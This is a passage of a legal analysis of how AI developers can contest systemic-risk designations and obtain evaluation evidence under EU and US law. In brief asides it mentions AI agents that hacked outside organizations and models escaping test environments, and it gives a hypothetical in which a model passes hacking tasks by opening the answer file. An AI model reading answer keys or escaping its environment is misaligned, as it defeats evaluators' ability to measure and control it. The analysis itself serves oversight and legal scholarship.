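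As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have publicly designated any model under Article 52(4) or rejected any developer's arguments. A rejection could easily go unnoticed, because the Commission must publish a list of systemic-risk models but not its exchanges with developers. The list would not show whether a developer had objected.

The Commission's enforcement powers are also only four months old. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the act, sent those requests on August 24 and asked developers of systemic-risk models additional questions. A developer below the threshold would be wise to treat such a request as a possible first step toward designation.

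In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. It is unresolved whether the act covers models that escape from a test environment, but that question is separate from whether a model belongs on the list.

Lawmakers amended the act in July through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists later deadlines for many high-risk systems, new prohibitions and a larger enforcement role for the AI Office among the changes. The European Commission's online edition of the act flags every amended passage and flags none in Articles 51 and 52. Mishcon de Reya's copies of Article 94 and Annex XIII predate the omnibus, so a developer should check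 both against the current text.

### Where a right to be heard comes from

Article 52(4) does not require the Commission to warn a developer, send it a draft or wait for a reply. Three other sources of law help provide these protections.

#### The Charter and the microscope case

The developer's broadest procedural right is the right to be heard under Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. A designation names one model and imposes costly duties on its developer, so it should easily count as the kind of adverse individual measure that triggers this right.

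The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, required hearings long before the Charter existed. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a German university had imported a Japanese electron microscope and wanted an exemption from customs duty, which was available only if no European manufacturer made an equivalent instrument. After consulting a group of experts, the Commission decided that a Philips microscope was equivalent. The rules gave the university no opportunity to address the experts or comment on the information they considered.

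The Court held the Commission's decision invalid. It reasoned that when officials have wide discretion over a technical question, procedural guarantees are of "even more fundamental importance". The Commission had to examine the facts carefully and impartially, hear the university and give adequate reasons. It had failed on all three. Nothing showed that the experts had the necessary technical knowledge, and the Court said that the university knew best what its research needed from a microscope.

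The parallel with AI is close. In both settings, the Commission decides whether one complex product is equivalent to others. An expert panel advises it, and the rules provide no hearing for the party that knows the product best. But the scientific panel specializes in AI, so a developer will find it harder to argue that its members lacked the expertise.

Later cases confirmed that the right applies even where the legislation does not mention it. In *Sopropé* (2008), a case about a Portuguese shoe importer, the Court also accepted that eight to fifteen days could in principle be long enough to answer a customs claim. Foreign companies can rely on the right too. A Chinese ironing-board manufacturer won *Foshan Shunde v. Council* (2009) because the Commission sent the Council its final proposal for an import duty before the company's ten days to comment were over.

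#### Article 94

The AI Act gives developers a more specific right, if it applies. Article 94 of the Act (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*) extends *Article 18* (2019) of Regulation 2019/1020, an EU law on checking products in the market, to developers of general-purpose models, with the necessary changes ("mutatis mutandis"). Under Article 18, an authority must state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the company what remedies it has and the deadlines for using them. It must also give the company at least ten working days to be heard before it decides, unless urgency makes that impossible. In that case, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the decision.

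Article 94 seems to cover designation, though no court has decided the point. The Commission could argue that it doesn't, because Article 94 is in the part of the act on supervision and enforcement, whereas designation is in an earlier chapter on classifying models. But nothing in Article 94 limits it to supervision and enforcement, and the scientific panel's alerts, which can lead directly to a designation, come from Article 90 in the same part of the act.

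#### The July 2026 implementing regulation

The European Commission's most detailed procedural rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which covers its evaluations of models and its proceedings for fines. A developer facing a fine receives preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer them in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. It can also ask for access to the file. A developer facing only a designation has none of these rights under the regulation.

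Two of the regulation's general provisions are worded broadly enough to apply if the Commission invited comments on a proposed designation. Whenever the Commission sets a time limit under the AI Act, Article 13 requires it to consider people's ability to exercise their right to be heard, and allows it to grant an extension on a reasoned request. Under Article 12, the time limit starts running on the next working day. The Commission could object that it adopted the regulation under powers limited to evaluations and fines, but it would then be arguing against the regulation's own wording.

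### When a missing hearing overturns a designation

A developer does not automatically win by proving that the Commission failed to hear it. In *G. and R.* (2013), a case about two migrants whose detention the Dutch authorities had extended, the Court of Justice said that a breach of the right to be heard leads to annulment only if the outcome could have been different without the breach.

A developer has to show only that it could have defended itself better, not that it would have changed the Commission's mind. In *Commission v. United Parcel Service* (2019), even a slight chance of a better defense was enough. The Commission had blocked UPS in 2013 from buying TNT Express, another parcel company, partly because of a statistical model of how the takeover would affect prices. The Commission had finished the final version of the model more than two months before the decision but never showed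 it to UPS. The Court upheld the annulment of the decision.

An AI evaluation resembles that statistical model because changes to the prompts, scoring or comparison group can alter the result. The developer cannot respond to a version it has not seen. If the Commission sends the developer its test results for comment and then runs a revised test, it should send the new results too.

A developer that was denied a hearing will still lose if it had nothing to add. In *Kamino* (2014), two customs agents complained that the Dutch authorities had demanded import duty without hearing them first. But the agents accepted the authorities' classification of the goods, so an earlier hearing would not have changed what they owed. Similarly, a developer that complains about procedure but identifies no mistake in the test gives the court little reason to think the result could have changed.

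*Kamino* also dealt with hearings held after the decision, which the Court was willing to accept if the agents could have had the demand for payment suspended in the meantime. Reassessment under Article 52(5) would fail that test, since the developer's duties continue throughout and it cannot use its old evidence. The test is more favorable to developers than the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic, in which the company's failed request for reconsideration counted against it.

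The UPS case shows, however, that a court victory can come too late. FedEx had already bought TNT when a court first annulled the Commission's decision in 2017.

### Whether designated developers have weaker protection

Lawmakers plausibly meant to provide less procedure for designations. They wrote a hearing into the act for fines and a right to present arguments for models above the threshold, so they could have done the same in Article 52(4). A designation starts safety duties that developers of larger models already have, but it does not punish anyone or take a model off the market. A long exchange would delay those duties while the public was using the model.

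Urgency could strengthen this argument. The Commission may order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the act. The developer of a model below the threshold has no systemic-risk duties to breach until the Commission designates the model. If officials learned that a small model was helping people attack hospitals, they might need to designate it quickly before they could enforce those duties. The need would be even more urgent if the developer was about to publish the weights.

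The opposing argument is that the general principles already provide the protections that matter. In the microscope case, the rules did not provide for a hearing, and the Court required one anyway. On this reading, the act did not need to repeat a right that the Charter already guarantees, and a designated developer can insist on being told the evidence and answering it, just as a developer facing a fine can.

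The second argument is right about whether a hearing is due, but the first describes more accurately what a developer can count on in practice. The fines procedure sets a minimum time for a reply and a way to request documents, and officials will follow these written steps routinely. A designated developer has ten working days at best, and only if Article 94 applies, which it may have to establish in court, perhaps years later.

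The Commission could remove most of the difference by voluntarily following the fines procedure. It would send the developer its preliminary findings, name the models it used for comparison and allow 21 days for an answer. That delay is small for a model that has been on sale for months, and following the procedure would deprive the developer of its easiest ground for annulment. In an emergency, the Commission could hear the developer after the designation.

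### A worked example

Suppose a Dutch company releases a model called Plover in September 2026. Plover has 200 billion parameters, and the company trained it on 5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common estimate allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 6 × 10²⁴

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning add 10²⁴, for a total of 7 × 10²⁴. That is 30 percent below the threshold, so the company does not have to make a systemic-risk notification. It has 3,000 registered business users in the EU, too few to trigger the presumption about reach. But the scientific panel notices that Plover is unusually good at using hacking tools.

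| Date | What happens | What the company should file |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | Plover goes on sale | Nothing with the Commission, but it should keep a dated record of its compute estimate |
| January 11, 2027 | The scientific panel sends an alert to the AI Office | If it hears of the alert, a request for a copy and for notice of any proposed designation |
| February 1 | The Commission proposes to designate Plover and allows ten working days for comments | By February 5, a request for the test details and a reasoned request for more time |
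| February 15 | The original deadline expires | A full reply, if the Commission has refused more time |
| March 1 | The extended deadline expires | The full reply, with signed statements from its engineers |
| March 22 | The Commission designates Plover | The documents that the new duties require and, by about June 1, any court action |
| September 27 | The six-month wait is over | A request for reassessment, if it has new reasons |

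In its February letter, the Commission says that Plover solved 60 of 100 hacking tasks and that the best of the advanced models solved 64, so the two look roughly equivalent. Plover's engineers then discover that a setup error left the answers readable in 20 of the tasks, and that Plover passed 18 of those by opening the answer file. On the 80 unaffected tasks, it solved only 42, or 52.5 percent.

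That alone does not help the company much, because the legal test is a comparison and the other model may have read the same files. The company should ask for the other model's results on the same 80 tasks. If it solved 56 (70 percent), the gap has grown from 4 percentage points to 17.5. The Commission might still call the models equivalent, but it would have to explain why.

The reply should also address the rest of Annex XIII, including Plover's size, its compute and its modest number of business users. It should not spend many pages on safeguards, which belong in the company's risk-management plan if it loses.

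Suppose the Commission had sent no letter in February and had designated Plover on March 22. The company should write to the Commission at once, explain the error in the 20 tasks and ask it to withdraw the decision. It should prepare a court action at the same time, since writing to the Commission does not extend the deadline for filing one. The faulty tasks would give it a strong case that a hearing could have changed the outcome.

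The company can ask for reassessment six months after March 22, which is September 22, and waiting until September 27 avoids a dispute about how to count the days. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* require developers to send such requests through EU SEND, its secure platform for documents. The faulty tasks are no longer new information by this point. A better argument would be that the best models now solve 76 of the 80 sound tasks while Plover still solves 42.

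The company should check how it has modified Plover before making that argument. The Commission treats a model and every later version that the same developer builds from the same large training run as one model, even if the later version has a new name. If the company improved Plover's hacking skills over the summer and sold the result as Plover 2, the Commission can judge Plover on Plover 2's score.

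## Obtaining the evidence behind a designation

Plover's engineers could find the setup error only because the Commission gave them details of the test. Officials may be less open when the file contains hazardous or secret material. EU rules deal with this mainly by controlling who may read each document, while American courts mostly ask whether the government has classified the material.

### The EU's two versions of the file

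The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 sets out how a developer facing a fine under the AI Act can see the documents the Commission has gathered for the case. The regulation took effect on August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so courts have had little time to interpret it.

These access rules do not cover designations, but the regulation's preamble links the rules to Article 41 of the Charter. A developer facing only a designation can rely on that article and ask the Commission to follow the same procedure.

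The developer gets access to the file only after the Commission sends its preliminary findings, so it has to study the file within the period for its reply, which is at least 21 days. The reply is limited to 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or about 235,000 characters, roughly the length of a short book. Annexes are exempt from the limit only if they are purely evidential, so the developer can attach test logs but not further legal argument. Documents that are not in an official EU language must be translated into one, which could take up much of a Chinese developer's 21 days.

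The developer itself receives every document that the findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information removed. The redactions could matter a great deal in a dispute over systemic risk, because the legal test compares the developer's model with others and a competitor may want to hide its model's scores. The Commission can require the competitor to justify each redaction and briefly describe the information removed. If the competitor does not, the Commission may treat that information as not confidential.

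An unredacted version of the file goes to a confidentiality ring, a small group of outsiders who may read secret documents but may not pass them to their client. The developer hires the ring's lawyers, economists and technical experts and gives the Commission their names in advance. The Commission may let them read some documents only at its offices. They can use the documents only in that case and in related proceedings under the AI Act.

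In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document even from the ring if disclosure would harm the party that supplied it more than it would help the developer's defense. It can also provide redacted documents instead of using a ring, to avoid disproportionate delay or administrative work. The right of access does not cover the internal documents and correspondence of the Commission, the scientific panel or national authorities.

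The exclusion of internal papers could cause the most trouble in an AI case. It clearly covers the panel's drafts and private disagreements, but it is less clear whether it covers the log of a test that the Commission's own staff ran. The Commission could call the log an internal document. The developer could reply that the regulation entitles it to every document mentioned in the findings, and that the UPS case was decided on the Commission's failure to disclose a statistical model. The developer has the better argument if the findings depend on the log, since nobody can check a score without knowing how the testers produced it.

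#### Shutting out the people who know the model

None of the developer's employees can join the ring, so the people who know the model best never see the full evidence. Suppose an outside expert reads a log in which Plover finishes 15 difficult tasks in under two seconds each. The expert might take the speed as a sign of skill. One of Plover's engineers might realize at once that the model was reusing answers stored from an earlier attempt, but the expert is not allowed to describe the log to the engineer.

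The developer can reduce this problem by briefing its experts thoroughly before they see the file. They can still ask general questions afterwards, but a very specific question could reveal what is in a document.

The ring's members also have one week to request a version of a document that the developer can read, or to ask the Commission to admit more outside experts. The Commission grants such requests only exceptionally, when the developer cannot defend itself properly otherwise. Even then, the process may take too long. Suppose the developer receives the findings on May 3, the ring gets the file on May 10, and its members request a readable version on May 17. The Commission agrees two days later, but the competitor that supplied the document objects on May 26. If the Commission follows its usual procedure for disputed secrets, it must issue a decision and wait at least another week, so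 the developer sees nothing before June 2, although its 21 days ran out around May 24. A developer should therefore ask for an extension as soon as the ring gets the file.

There are good reasons to keep a developer's employees from seeing the evidence. An engineer who has read about a competitor's training methods cannot forget them, and one who has seen the test questions could help the next model pass. These reasons are weaker for a document about the developer's own model. The Commission could remove the test questions from it and let the engineers study the rest.

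The field is also small, and many people who could analyze a frontier model's test results work for AI companies or hope to. If a ring member takes a job with the developer or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end, both the member and the developer must tell the Commission about the terms. The member must also give assurances about access to the documents and continued secrecy. The rule does not ban such jobs, but it may deter some experts from joining a ring.

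### Tests that leave the developer no log

A developer may need its own records to check the Commission's test, but the Commission can prevent it from keeping them. Article 2 of the regulation lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system during a test, and may ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have. This helps them find abilities that an ordinary user would miss, but it also means they may be testing something quite different from the product on sale.

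The Commission can also require the developer to disable any logging that could record what the evaluators do, as far as needed to protect the test's integrity and confidentiality. It has a strong argument for this power, because a full log would give the developer the test questions, and a company watching live could recognize the test and make the model behave more cautiously.

Without a log, the developer may be unable to explain a result it disagrees with. Suppose the Commission reports that a model solved 60 of 100 tasks, but the model solved only 25 percent of similar tasks in the developer's own test. The evaluators may have allowed three tries per task, which would raise a 25 percent success rate to about 58 percent if the tries were independent. Or they may have used prompts that contained hints, switched off a safeguard, or tested a newer version. With a log, the developer could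 find the cause in minutes. Without one, it has to guess which difference to address in its reply.

The regulation does not require the Commission to keep its own log, so before the test begins, the developer should ask it to keep one. The developer can also propose to keep records that do not reveal the questions, such as the model version, the settings, the number of requests and any server errors. The words "to the extent necessary" support this proposal, because a count of requests reveals very little. The developer should also save an exact copy of the model, because technical methods for retesting a finding are much less useful if nobody can identify the version the Commission tested.

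#### Objecting to an expert

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the test. Under Article 3, the Commission must consider whether the experts share owners, managers, staff or resources with any developer, and must look at their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must make a declaration of interests and commit to protecting confidential information.

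A developer can submit a reasoned objection to an expert. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, which is a high standard. The regulation sets no deadline for telling the developer the expert's name. A developer should ask for the name before it grants access, because a test will be much harder to undo once a biased expert has run it.

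The Commission can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, so the same person could help write an alert about a model and run the test that confirms it. The regulation's detailed independence criteria concern ties to companies and do not mention earlier opinions. The developer could still object that the expert had prejudged the result, but the Commission would probably answer that the person who noticed the danger is well qualified to test for it.

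### When EU officials say disclosure would endanger security

The regulation deals mostly with business secrets. The Court of Justice set a minimum standard for security secrets in two judgments in the summer of 2013.

The first was the Court of Justice of the European Union's *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013). ZZ, a French and Algerian national, had lived lawfully in Britain for 15 years when officials refused to let him back into the country in 2006, citing security grounds. A British tribunal heard his appeal partly in secret. Two "special advocates" argued for him, but after seeing the secret evidence they needed the tribunal's permission to discuss the case with him. He lost, and the tribunal admitted in its public judgment that officials had told him little of the case against him, and nothing about "the critical issues".

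The Court of Justice held that a government must prove, and judges must not presume, that disclosure would harm its security. Even if the government proves this, it must tell the person the essence of the grounds for the decision. The underlying evidence can stay secret, for example where disclosure would endanger someone's life or reveal how investigators work, but the judge must then consider whether the secrecy makes that evidence less convincing. When the case returned to England, the Court of Appeal accepted that confidentiality could affect how officials disclosed the essence of the grounds but could not justify withholding it, according to WLR Daily's *ZZ (France) v Secretary of State for the Home Department (No 2)* (2014).

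The second judgment, known as *Kadi II*, applied similar principles to the EU's own institutions. The EU had frozen Yassin Kadi's assets because a United Nations committee had listed him as linked to Al-Qaeda. The Court held that when someone challenges such a decision, the authority must prove its reasons and cannot cite secrecy to keep evidence from the judges. If it does not produce the evidence, the judges decide on the material they have and disregard any reason that this material does not support. European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013) explains that Kadi won because nobody had substantiated any of the reasons. The Commission had only the committee's summary, so he did not win because it had withheld evidence.

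The Court also found one accusation too vague to answer. The accusation was that Kadi had owned Albanian firms that funneled money to extremists, but it did not identify the firms or the extremists or give any dates. A statement that a model "has dangerous biological capabilities" would be similarly vague if it did not identify the kind of task, the model version or the result.

Neither judgment concerned a technical test, and it is uncertain how much detail the essence of the grounds would include for an AI model. But both rely on the Charter's right to an effective remedy, which also protects developers the Commission designates. The Commission could probably keep a dangerous laboratory protocol secret, but it would struggle to justify withholding what the model did with it.

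### Unclassified evidence in the United States

American law gives a developer with a protected interest a right to see the unclassified evidence against it. This rule dates to the D.C. Circuit's decision in *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), and the court applied it in *Hesai* this year.

In 1999 the secretary of state had designated the council and another Iranian opposition group, the People's Mojahedin, as a single foreign terrorist organization. The designation froze their money in American banks and made it a crime to give them material support. The secretary could rely on press reports and hearsay. The D.C. Circuit (1999) had already noted in an earlier case that the statute did not provide for advance notice or an adversary hearing.

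In 2001 the court held that before designating a group, the secretary must normally show it the unclassified material and let it reply, at least in writing. The government had argued that mistakes were less likely because the secretary had to consult the attorney general and the treasury secretary. The court was unconvinced, since consulting other officials tells the affected party nothing. The same reasoning would apply to the requirement that the NSA director consult other officials before labeling an AI model.

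The court applied the rule to a company in *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American firm with two Chinese owners, had bought four companies developing wind farms in Oregon. A government committee that reviews foreign investments found a security risk, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them. Ralls had met the committee's officials, given a presentation and answered their questions. The court said this was not enough because Ralls had not seen the evidence and so could not "tailor its submission" to the government's concerns. A developer that has spent weeks in talks with an agency could make the same argument if the agency never showed it the test result.

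Ralls got its evidence through the ruling, but slowly. According to *Judge Orders CFIUS to Disclose Unclassified Information to Ralls*, a notice from the law firm Wiley, a district judge ordered the committee to disclose its unclassified information and factual findings, to let Ralls reply in writing, and then to send the president an updated recommendation. The government handed over 3,487 pages on November 21, 2014, according to Mondaq's *US Government Produces Unclassified Documents in Litigation Regarding CFIUS Review*. That was almost 26 months after the president's order, whereas the review that led to such an order could take at most 90 days.

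Anthropic might have used this rule in June. The jailbreak of Fable 5 came from Amazon's researchers, so at least their original report may have been unclassified. If the department relied on it and Anthropic could show a protected interest, *Ralls* would support a demand for a copy. The department could object that an unclassified report can still be dangerous if it describes a working attack. A judge could sensibly address this with a protective order limiting who may read the report and what they may do with it. The department might also claim executive privilege, which protects some of the executive branch's internal communications. The court in *Ralls* left open whether that privilege could block disclosure.

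### Classified evidence in American courts

An American developer has no general right to see classified evidence. The statute in the Iranian groups' case lets the government show it to the judges alone, in private (*ex parte* and *in camera*). The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for many sanctions, has a similar provision. The D.C. Circuit (2003) later upheld another designation of the People's Mojahedin and found that the secretary had fully complied with the Constitution.

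The 2001 case shows how hard it is to argue against a secret file. In 1997 the State Department had declined to treat the council as an alias of the People's Mojahedin, but two years later it reversed that decision. The council said the only new evidence was an FBI agent's secondhand statement about fundraising. The judges, who had read the classified file, said they could neither confirm nor deny this, and they upheld the finding without saying what was in the file. An AI developer could similarly spend its whole brief attacking a published benchmark when the agency had relied on a different one.

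An agency must still disclose the unclassified evidence before it decides. In 2010 the court sent another decision about the People's Mojahedin back to the State Department so that the group could review and rebut the unclassified evidence, as Courthouse News reported. The department had provided an unclassified summary only after making its decision.

#### Summaries and cleared lawyers

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has required more. *Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. United States Department of the Treasury* (2012) concerned an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen over alleged support for terrorism. The court let the Treasury rely on classified evidence but held that officials must take reasonable steps to reduce the resulting unfairness. It discussed two such steps, writing an unclassified summary (often called a gist) and letting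 a lawyer with a security clearance read the evidence.

The Treasury did not claim that either step would have endangered security in this case. It said that it had designated many people and that the extra work could overwhelm its staff. The court thought this concern had "little practical reality" and noted that the Treasury had produced a three-page summary in another case. The workload argument would be even weaker for frontier AI, where an agency is unlikely to designate more than a few developers a year.

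A gist can be useful without including anything dangerous. In the earlier example, the agency told Heron's developer only that the model's score exceeded the threshold. Without revealing any of the tasks, it could instead write that testers ran Heron version 2.1 on 40 tasks involving industrial control software, with its safeguards off and ten tries per task, and that it solved 26 when the threshold was 20. The developer could then reply that it had already replaced version 2.1, that no customer can turn off the safeguards, or that one try per task would be more realistic. But if even mentioning industrial control software would reveal to an enemy what officials are worried about, a cleared lawyer may be the only option.

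Lawyers with security clearances may not know enough about AI to spot a faulty test, and they cannot ask the developer's uncleared engineers about it. The developer could ask the agency to give access to one of the developer's engineers who has a clearance. Anthropic supplies defense and intelligence agencies, so it may well employ such engineers. The court discussed only lawyers, but it reasoned that showing classified material to someone with the appropriate clearance does not by definition endanger security, which would seem to apply to engineers too. The agency could answer, as the court recognized, that it may sometimes have good reason to withhold material even from people with clearances.

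Knowing the grounds can also help a developer fix the problem instead of disputing it. One of the charity's directors, who was on the sanctions list, said he would have resigned if he had known that his listing counted against the charity. The court was skeptical, because he was apparently still on the board two years after the charity learned the reason. But an AI developer that knew officials were worried about one tool could often switch it off the same day.

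Georgetown Law's *al-Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Dep’t of Treasury* summarizes the ruling on the charity as finding that the process was unconstitutional in several ways but the designation was appropriate. In June 2012 the Department of Justice (2012) told the speaker of the House that it would not ask the Supreme Court to review the decision. The decision remains a useful precedent for a Californian developer that can sue in its home state, but it does not bind the D.C. Circuit.

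#### How the courts handled the TikTok evidence

The government also relied on classified evidence when it defended the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. It redacted whole paragraphs from its filings, and Lawfare pointed out that readers often could not tell even in general terms what the secret evidence was meant to prove. The government replied that federal law prohibits publicly disclosing secret and top secret information, and that the D.C. Circuit had repeatedly allowed such filings. TikTok objected to them in *TTI v. Garland Petitioners Emergency Motion for Injunction* (2024), and stressed that the government admitted it had no evidence that China had ever manipulated what Americans saw on the app or misused their data.

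Both courts avoided the dispute by upholding the law on the public record alone, the D.C. Circuit in December 2024 and the Supreme Court in January 2025. Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed this in a separate opinion, writing that efforts to bring secret evidence into court "present obvious constitutional concerns" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Classified Evidence in the Tiktok Case*, 2025).

A developer can cite Gorsuch's opinion, but the courts' approach in the TikTok case may not help it much. Those courts were reviewing a law, and could uphold Congress's judgment about a future risk by relying on public information about TikTok and China. A designation may depend entirely on one test, and if the agency's whole benchmarking process is classified, the public record may contain almost nothing for a court to rely on. The judges would then have to read the classified file or rule against the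 agency. In the *DJI* case in August, the D.C. Circuit told the district judge that reading the classified record was one way to deal with a redacted finding.

### Whether a judge can catch the mistakes

The government has a strong case for keeping some evidence from developers. A document that looks harmless to a judge may show a foreign intelligence officer how the United States collects information, as the D.C. Circuit recognized in 2001. Lawyers can also leak evidence, and the Ninth Circuit cited a case in which disclosure to a limited number of lawyers had led to the unauthorized release of military secrets. If the evidence comes from an AI test, there is the added risk that someone could learn from a single page how to carry out an attack. The government can also argue that secret evidence is still subject to review, because independent judges can read all of it.

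Judges who hear from only one side are poorly placed to notice technical mistakes. In *Al Haramain*, the court warned that simple factual errors may go uncorrected when the person who could easily explain them does not know about the accusation. Judge Lin could see that the Defense Department's claim about disabling Claude was unsupported only because Anthropic's executives had read the memorandum and answered it. If she had seen only the memorandum, she might well have believed the claim.

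Secret evidence can also fail to address the conduct of the people it is used against. In a 1995 case that *Al Haramain* discusses, the government used classified information against immigrants it called a threat to national security. A judge read the file and found that it described the activities of an organization to which they nominally belonged, but nothing they had done themselves. An agency's secret file could likewise show that hackers want to misuse AI, or that models of a certain size are often dangerous, without showing what the developer's own model can do. A careful judge could catch that kind of error without help, as the judge did in the 1995 case, but would need an engineer to catch a technical flaw, such as a test that gave the model the answers.

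Most of the government's reasons for secrecy apply to the test questions, the attack methods and the intelligence sources. They seldom justify hiding which version the agency tested, how many tries it allowed or what score the model got. Those facts can occasionally be sensitive too, for instance if an enemy could infer from the threshold which attacks American defenses cannot stop. But an agency should have to justify withholding each specific fact instead of classifying the whole result by default.

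### How the two systems compare

The EU offers developers more certainty about how security secrets are handled, while the United States has clearer case law on showing developers ordinary evidence before a decision takes effect.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who can demand evidence | Any developer facing an adverse individual decision | A developer that stands to lose a protected interest |
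| Evidence that is not secret | Documents that the preliminary findings mention, in cases about fines; for designations, the Charter's general right to see the file | The unclassified evidence on which officials relied, normally before the decision takes effect |
| A competitor's trade secrets | A confidentiality ring of outside lawyers and experts, in cases about fines | No fixed procedure, though a judge can issue a protective order |
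| Security secrets | Always the essence of the grounds | In the Ninth Circuit, a summary or a cleared lawyer where possible; in the D.C. Circuit, no right to see them |
| Officials' internal papers | Mostly excluded | Possibly protected by executive privilege |

EU and D.C. Circuit law differ most when officials announce a conclusion and keep everything else secret. In the EU, the developer should win such a case, because the court must ensure that the developer knows the essence of the grounds. In the D.C. Circuit, judges can read the classified file, find it sufficient and uphold the designation without telling the developer why. In the Iranian groups' case, the court said its task was to decide whether the secretary had enough information "on the face of things", which leaves little room to question how a test was run.

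The EU's advantage is smaller in practice than it looks. A developer may wait years for a court to rule that it should have been told the grounds for its designation, and its duties continue in the meantime. An American agency that follows *Ralls* must give the developer the unclassified evidence before it acts, while a reply can still change the decision.

A developer that faces both authorities over the same model cannot simply combine the two sets of rights. Suppose its experts learn from a document in a European confidentiality ring that a cyber test is faulty, and the Commerce Department has relied on the same test. The experts may not use the document against the department, because the regulation limits the document's use to proceedings under the AI Act. The developer would have to find the fault again from its own records or from what the department is willing to disclose.

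## Testing hazardous or secret evaluation evidence without spreading it

A developer should request each document in an evaluation file separately. Most reasons for secrecy cover only part of the file, so an agency that would refuse a request for "the evaluation" might still release some of the documents.

### The parts of an evaluation file

| Part | Why officials may withhold it | What the developer loses without it |
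|---|---|---|
| Task descriptions | They may reveal which attacks worry officials | The argument that the tasks do not measure the danger |
| Test items | They may be hazardous, and a developer could train on them | The chance to find ambiguous tasks and wrong answer keys |
| Model outputs | They may contain attack code or hazardous instructions | Evidence that the model cheated or that someone misgraded it |
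| Scoring rules | They may contain answers, or help a developer train a model to please the grader | The argument that the grader was too generous |
| Elicitation method | It may include a working jailbreak | The chance to fix the flaw, or to show that few users could exploit it |
| Human baselines | Seldom dangerous, though they may identify government staff | A way to check a claim such as "better than most experts" |
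| Scores | The threshold may reveal what national defenses cannot stop | A way to check the arithmetic and the margin of error |
| Comparisons with rival models | Rivals' trade secrets | The means to contest a finding that two models are equivalent |
| Intelligence sources | Disclosure may endanger people or expose methods | An answer to claims that attackers are already using the model |

The worry about spoiling a test is well founded. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Xu and colleagues, who found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined. Leaks can be accidental, so a developer's promise not to train on the items is only a partial safeguard. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) would hold back a large share of any test set, because a developer can use published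 items to generate similar training data.

The same Canadian department would keep jailbreak methods out of publications, but it suggests sending them securely to the model's developer, which can fix the flaw. By that standard, the "verbal evidence" that Anthropic says it received in June was too little. The Commerce Department does not have to follow Canadian advice, but it would have trouble arguing that a jailbreak of Fable 5 was too dangerous to show to its developer.

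Human baselines are easy to overlook because they look like background information. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a reasoning test with 37 questions, compared AI models with five people. Its best estimate put OpenAI's GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but the paper's more cautious claim, made with 95 percent confidence, is that the model was at the 86th percentile or higher. An official who quotes the higher figure should also disclose the number of people tested, which is safe to make public.

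Evaluators already have guidance on publishing results from hazardous tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, drawing on advice from 23 experts. The criteria call for at least one sample item, with the dangerous details blacked out. The paper's example hides the pathogen and the procedure but keeps the question's structure, the approximate length of the missing passages and a note that the item is of about average difficulty. Under the proposal, if a detail is too sensitive to print, an independent body reads it and publishes a statement about it.

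The standard is for developers' own reports, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three such reports with it. A designated developer could use the same checklist to tell an agency exactly what is missing from the agency's notice, but should expect officials to check the developer's published reports against it too.

### Protecting what the developer hands over

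Developers also depend on secrecy. To test a model thoroughly, officials may need its weights and details of its training and safeguards. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model with the safeguards removed.

In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data that is strictly necessary. They must secure it against cyberattacks and delete it once they no longer need it. The Commission's implementing regulation extends these rules to the outside experts who run the Commission's tests. The Commission must consider experts' security arrangements before appointing them and may dismiss any who fail to keep secrets safe.

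The duty to delete data could hurt a developer that wants to contest a test result. If the Commission deletes its copy of the model and the test logs as soon as the test ends, nobody can repeat the test. The developer should ask the Commission in writing to keep both until any court case is over. The Commission would still need them to defend its decision, so keeping them seems consistent with Article 78.

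In the United States, several older laws protect companies' confidential information. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone, including a competitor, request federal records, but its fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without legal authority. A company cannot sue under that act, but *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) allows it to challenge a planned disclosure under the Administrative Procedure Act.

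An assurance of confidentiality can also have constitutional weight. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret data about its pesticides. The Supreme Court treated the data as property and said the government could owe compensation for disclosing data submitted under an express statutory guarantee of confidentiality. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted when no guarantee was in force.

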